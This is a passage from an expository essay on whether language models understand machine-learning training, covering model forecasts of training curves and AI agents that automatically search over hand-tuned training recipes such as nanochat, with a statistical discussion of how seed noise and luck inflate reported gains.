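Two further experiments come closer to testing counterfactual knowledge. In the first, language models saw two finished curves from the same sweep (a set of runs that vary a few settings) and had to say which settings produced which curve. The strongest were right 82% to 86% of the time, but three of the nine models did no better than chance. The models could not foresee the effects of settings, however. In the second experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the models' own forecasts to match settings to curves, and the matches were close to chance.

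In the second experiment, the researchers trained 72 copies of a model with 124 million weights. In half of them, they froze the word vectors from step 150 onward, after the part of the run that the forecasters saw. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 read a description of this change and picked the better run in all 36 pairs. Sol also predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured rise was 0.116.

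This is a good forecast of both direction and size, but all 36 pairs test the same change with different seeds and settings. The effect was also almost 20 times the standard deviation between seeds that the paper reports for a controlled sweep (0.006). Opus 5 was right on 73% of 33 pairs that tested a subtler change, to how long the learning rate takes to fall at the end of training.

### Understanding or lookup

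A forecaster may be right because it knows how training works or because it has seen nearly the same experiment before, and accuracy on familiar recipes can't distinguish the two. One predictor that Zhao and colleagues trained on past runs scored 0.79 when those runs included others from the same sweep, and 0.28 when they did not. A language model has little advantage when close matches are available. Given the three most similar past runs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.80 and a numerical method scored 0.82.

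Transfer is a better test, and Wang and colleagues' findings are the best evidence that language models do more than look up past results. Given records from other environments, a nearest-neighbour method did much worse than Opus 5 did without any records, but the same records improved Opus 5's ranking of the recipes. Opus 5 must therefore have allowed, at least roughly, for differences between the recipes. By Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, this makes its knowledge deeper than a table of past results.

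That transfer covers a narrow range, however. All five targets are language models with fewer than 200 million weights, and two of them use the same recipe at different sizes. Knowledge of one kind of training can also fail on another. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on public runs, and these predicted loss curves as well as the best language models did. But they predicted reinforcement learning rewards less accurately than repeating the last value would, and training on more public runs made those predictions even worse.

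Ylikoski also requires people to state the principles behind their predictions, but the models that forecast research results most accurately give no reasons. Wen and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's score from about 51% to 77% by training it on answers alone, but when they trained it to write out its reasoning first, it scored 48%. Mule and colleagues' model that explains its choices reached 71%, which was 6 points below their model that only answers.

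A system can make good predictions without finding the correct explanation. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) is a small, unfinished study of AI systems investigating invented universes. Of its 20 graded trials, 10 ended with good predictions, but in six of those the system had not found the real mechanism. In three other trials, the system had found the mechanism but predicted badly.

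By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's community standard, an archive of experiments and a model that can read it still add to what the field understands, because they let researchers answer more what-if questions correctly. But an engineer can't easily tell when to trust the answers. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 on one of the Kaggle contests and 0.39 on another, and she would have to run many of the experiments to find out which of the two her task resembled.

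## Automated search over training recipes that people had already tuned

Running a five-minute experiment is often easier than predicting its result. In 2026, engineers began letting AI agents (language models that can write and run code) change and test training recipes, including some that experts had already tuned by hand. Any gain an agent finds in those recipes comes from a change that the experts had misjudged or never considered.

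### The five-minute loop

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a program called autoresearch in March 2026. It gives an agent one file of code containing a small language model, its optimizer and its training loop. The agent changes something in the file, trains the model for five minutes on one processor and measures the loss on held-out text in bits per byte. If the loss is lower than before, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else. The code that measures the loss stays fixed in a separate file.

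The five-minute limit allows about 12 experiments an hour. It makes any two changes comparable, even if one alters the size of the network. It also means that the score depends partly on speed, because a recipe that computes faster gets more training done. VentureBeat reports that the loss fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in one overnight run of 126 experiments.

### What the agent changed in nanochat

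Karpathy then ran an agent for two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, his small language model, which he had thought was already fairly well tuned. According to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. When he applied them to a 24-layer version, the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

Schmid describes some of the changes in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*. Adam's β values, the weight decay schedule and the starting weights were all some way from their best settings. One set of word vectors had no regularization. Nanochat also normalized the vectors that produce its attention scores but had no multiplier to scale the scores up afterwards, so its attention was spread too thinly. For example, if two words have scores of 1 and 0, the first gets 73% of the attention, but multiplying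 the scores by 3 raises its share to 95%.

The result on the larger model is good evidence that the gains are real, because the agent had not searched at that size. There would be no reason to expect a change kept by luck at 12 layers to help at 24. But the 11% comes from all the changes together, so some of them may do nothing.

### Seven gains in 75 experiments

In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) had a team of nine agents work on the same five-minute task. Six ran experiments, while three analysts studied the results and proposed new experiments. All nine could see a record of what had failed. In 75 experiments, the team accepted seven changes, which together lowered the loss from 0.99476 to 0.97769.

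| Change | Gain (bits per byte) | Reason the agents recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Batch halved, from 524,288 to 262,144 tokens | 0.0090 | About twice as many steps |
| Width raised from 512 to 768 | 0.0036 | More weights and a better-scaled learning rate |
| Muon's matrix calculation cut from 5 rounds to 4 | 0.0011 | Four rounds are accurate enough |
| Attention window halved in some layers | 0.0005 | 2.8% more steps |
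| The same window halved again | 0.0004 | 2.2% more steps |
| Safety margin of 2% removed from Muon | 0.0006 | Exact normalization |
| Layers cut from 8 to 7 | 0.0019 | 14% more steps with 8% fewer weights |

The paper reports an acceptance rate of 10.7% (8 in 75) because it counts the first run of the unchanged recipe as accepted. If only real changes count as accepted, the rate is 9.3%.

### Why a smaller batch wins against the clock

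Halving the batch produced more than half of the total gain. A processor handles about the same number of tokens in five minutes whatever the batch size, so halving the batch allows twice as many steps. But each gradient then averages over half as many tokens, which makes it about 41% noisier.

Early in training, taking more steps helps more than computing each gradient more accurately. Suppose each step covers 0.1% of the remaining distance to the minimum in some direction. Then 55% of the distance is left after 600 steps, and 30% after 1,200. Later, when little distance remains, noise in the gradient matters more. Even within five minutes of training, a smaller batch eventually hurts. When the agents halved the batch a second time, the loss rose by 0.0056.

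Anyone who knows this argument could have guessed that a smaller batch was worth trying, and the agents did. In a version of the experiment where six agents could not see one another's results, five found this gain within their first two experiments. It was also the first gain in a run that Karpathy published, in which his agent kept 15 of 83 experiments, according to Garry's List.

The best batch size depends on the length of training, however. In February 2026 Karpathy had raised nanochat's batch to about a million tokens for runs of nearly three hours, and the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. The agents' gain therefore doesn't show that he had chosen the wrong batch size for the runs he cared about.

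### How the loop rewards luck

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes and none of them has any effect. Scores still vary with the seed, so some changes will look like improvements. Counting the starting recipe as the first run, the k-th run is the best so far with probability 1/k. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

By the formula for the expected best of n trials, luck alone would make the recorded loss about 2.5 standard deviations better than the recipe's true average. The standard deviation between seeds on this task is about 0.001, so luck would produce an apparent gain of about 0.0025. The AutoScientists agents gained 0.0171, about seven times as much, so luck can't explain most of their gain. It could explain the three smallest improvements, each of which is less than one standard deviation.

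AutoScientists includes a check against this. If a change beats the best recipe so far by more than two standard deviations, the agents accept it at once. If it wins by less, they train again with a second seed and accept the change only if both runs beat the best recipe. The standard deviation comes from the pairs of runs that these checks produce:

σ = √( Σ d² / 2n )

where d is the difference between the two runs in a pair and n is the number of pairs.

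If the best recipe's recorded score equals its true average, a change with no effect has a 26% chance of passing the check, compared with 50% for a single run. The chance falls to about 3% if the recorded score was one standard deviation above that average by luck. A search that accepts a few false gains will therefore end up with a recorded score that is hard to beat, and it will stall.

Properly testing the smallest gains would take longer than the agents' whole search, which took about 6.4 hours. By the sample-size formula for reinforcement learning, confirming a gain of 0.0005 would take about 63 runs of each recipe, or more than ten hours of training.

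### Eight seeds for a record

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, using eight processors, to a validation loss of 3.28 or lower on a collection of web text. According to Trendshift's copy of the contest page, the first record was 45 minutes, in May 2024. It soon fell to 31.4 minutes after someone tuned the learning rate and changed how the model encodes word positions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that the Muon optimizer was contributed to the speedrun before large models such as Kimi K2 used it. By April 2026, four recent contributions had come from AI agents.

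If a single run could set a record, a contestant could keep rerunning the same recipe until a lucky seed reached the target early. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Agent*, had agents compete in a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time, and verified each record by averaging eight seeds. Averaging eight runs divides the standard deviation by √8, or about 2.8. The best of 100 changes with no effect would then look only 0.9 single-run standard deviations better than it is, instead of 2.5.

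Testing every change with eight runs takes a lot of compute, but an agent can screen ideas with less compute and use eight runs only for the promising ones. If those runs use new seeds, the luck that made an idea look promising during screening does not affect their results. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about 90 screening experiments and set 19 records that passed the eight-seed test.

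### Progress that vanishes on a rerun

The AutoScientists check caught the clearest case. After successfully halving the attention window twice, the agents halved it again, to a sixteenth. This helped with one seed but not the other, so they rejected it. Karpathy's simpler rule uses only one run, so it would have kept the change if the lucky seed had come first.

The agents' results included other false progress. The published code gives a loss of 0.998 for the starting recipe, but the AutoScientists agents got 0.99476 when they ran it unchanged. That gap is larger than five of their seven gains. A faster machine may have caused it, since runs are limited by time and a faster machine completes more steps. The paper measures the search's improvement from 0.998, so about a sixth of it came from running the same recipe again. In a later search that began from a recipe they had already improved,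 the agents accepted seven more "improvements" in 93 experiments, but one of the seven was a new measurement of the starting recipe.

People who evaluate agents can make the same mistake. Gao and colleagues used 0.9777 as the full AutoScientists system's result and compared it with versions that lacked one part. A version whose agents could not reorganize their teams during the search reached 0.9794, and Gao and colleagues read the difference as a sign that reorganizing helps. But three independent searches by the full system ended at 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780, so one did slightly worse than the version without reorganization. The comparison accounted for noise between training runs but not between searches.

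Searches can differ much more than that. In *ALPHALAB*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran five searches from identical inputs, with 20 minutes of training per experiment. The best losses ranged from 0.964 to 1.020, with a standard deviation of 0.025. They also ran one search without the "playbook", a set of notes that the agents update as they go. Its best loss was 0.9941, which they describe as 2.5% worse than the full system. But the full system averaged 0.994 over its five searches, so the playbook's apparent benefit came from comparing one search without it to one of the better searches with it. They do warn that comparisons between single searches are only indicative.

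A measurement error can waste an entire search. In the same study, agents using the smaller model GPT-5.1-mini ran 33 experiments with a faulty loss calculation that gave values from zero to infinity. They found the error only after using up the whole budget.

None of these studies reports how many of an agent's accepted changes would still improve results with eight new seeds. Karpathy came closest by testing the changes on a larger model, but he tested them together.

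### Did the experts not know, or not look?

Karpathy's case is the better evidence of a gap in expert knowledge. He knew the recipe well and believed it was well tuned, but the agent made it 11% faster. Some of the faults were omissions, such as the missing multiplier, rather than slightly wrong values.

The AutoScientists results are more favorable to the experts. Most of the agents' changes made the recipe worse. For example, they tested four other lengths for the final fall in the learning rate, and all did worse than the original. Their seven improvements lowered the loss by only 1.7%, though even a small drop in loss can otherwise take a lot more computation to achieve. Experts also hadn't spent years tuning this recipe for five-minute runs on a single processor, so the agents were partly adapting it to a new time limit.

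Some critics of autoresearch say that an ordinary automatic tuner would have found most of its changes faster. That is probably true of the changes to batch sizes and learning rates, and Google's Vizier, an automatic tuner, found such settings for the LSTM in 2017. If so, those gains only show that nobody had bothered to run the search, even though 75 five-minute runs take only about six hours on one processor.

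But a tuner varies only the settings that someone has listed, so it can't introduce a new multiplier. An agent can read the code and add one. AutoScientists' analysts also scan the code for numbers that no experiment has varied. If people comparing optimizers had done the same, they might have noticed ε years earlier.

Most of the gains look like the result of a search that experts could have run but hadn't. The larger gains are better evidence of how well people understand training. Experts could probably have predicted the effect of halving the batch size in a five-minute run if someone had asked. The missing multiplier shows a real gap in their understanding, because they did not know to ask about it.

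### Reasons or only better settings

The AutoScientists logs contain a reason for each accepted change and for many rejected ones, and some of these reasons are useful. For example, "more steps in the time allowed" explains the smaller batch, the shorter attention windows and the removed layer. It also predicts that these changes would lose their advantage if the limit were on steps instead of minutes. The agents' report also gives results that would count against its general findings. The claim about steps would be weakened if doubling the steps without adding tokens brought no improvement on some other task with a time limit.

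Other explanations are untested guesses. Widening the network also changed its learning rate, because the code scales the rate with the width. The analysts credit most of the gain to the learning rate. Changing only the learning rate would test this, but the list of accepted changes includes no such run.

Some of the recorded reasons only restate the result. The agents tried making each layer's feed-forward network 3 and 5 times as wide as the layer itself, and both were worse than the original 4. They explained this by calling 4 a "narrow local optimum". In the version of the system without analysts, the agents accepted 5 and later 6. The best value evidently depended on what else had already changed, so recording "keep it at 4" in a log would mislead anyone working from a different recipe.

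The agents wrote these explanations after seeing the results, when explanations are easy to think of. They also ranked ideas by expected effect before running them, but the paper scores the final recipes, not the rankings. Recording and scoring the agents' forecasts, as in the previous section, would show how much they understood beforehand.

The agents rarely run experiments to find out why something works. Karten and colleagues counted how often agents in the speedrun experimented outside the training script, for example by trying an optimizer on made-up gradients before using it in a real run. Kimi K3 did so 3 times in 331 training runs with Karten and colleagues' software, and 3 times in 1,009 training runs with its developer's software.
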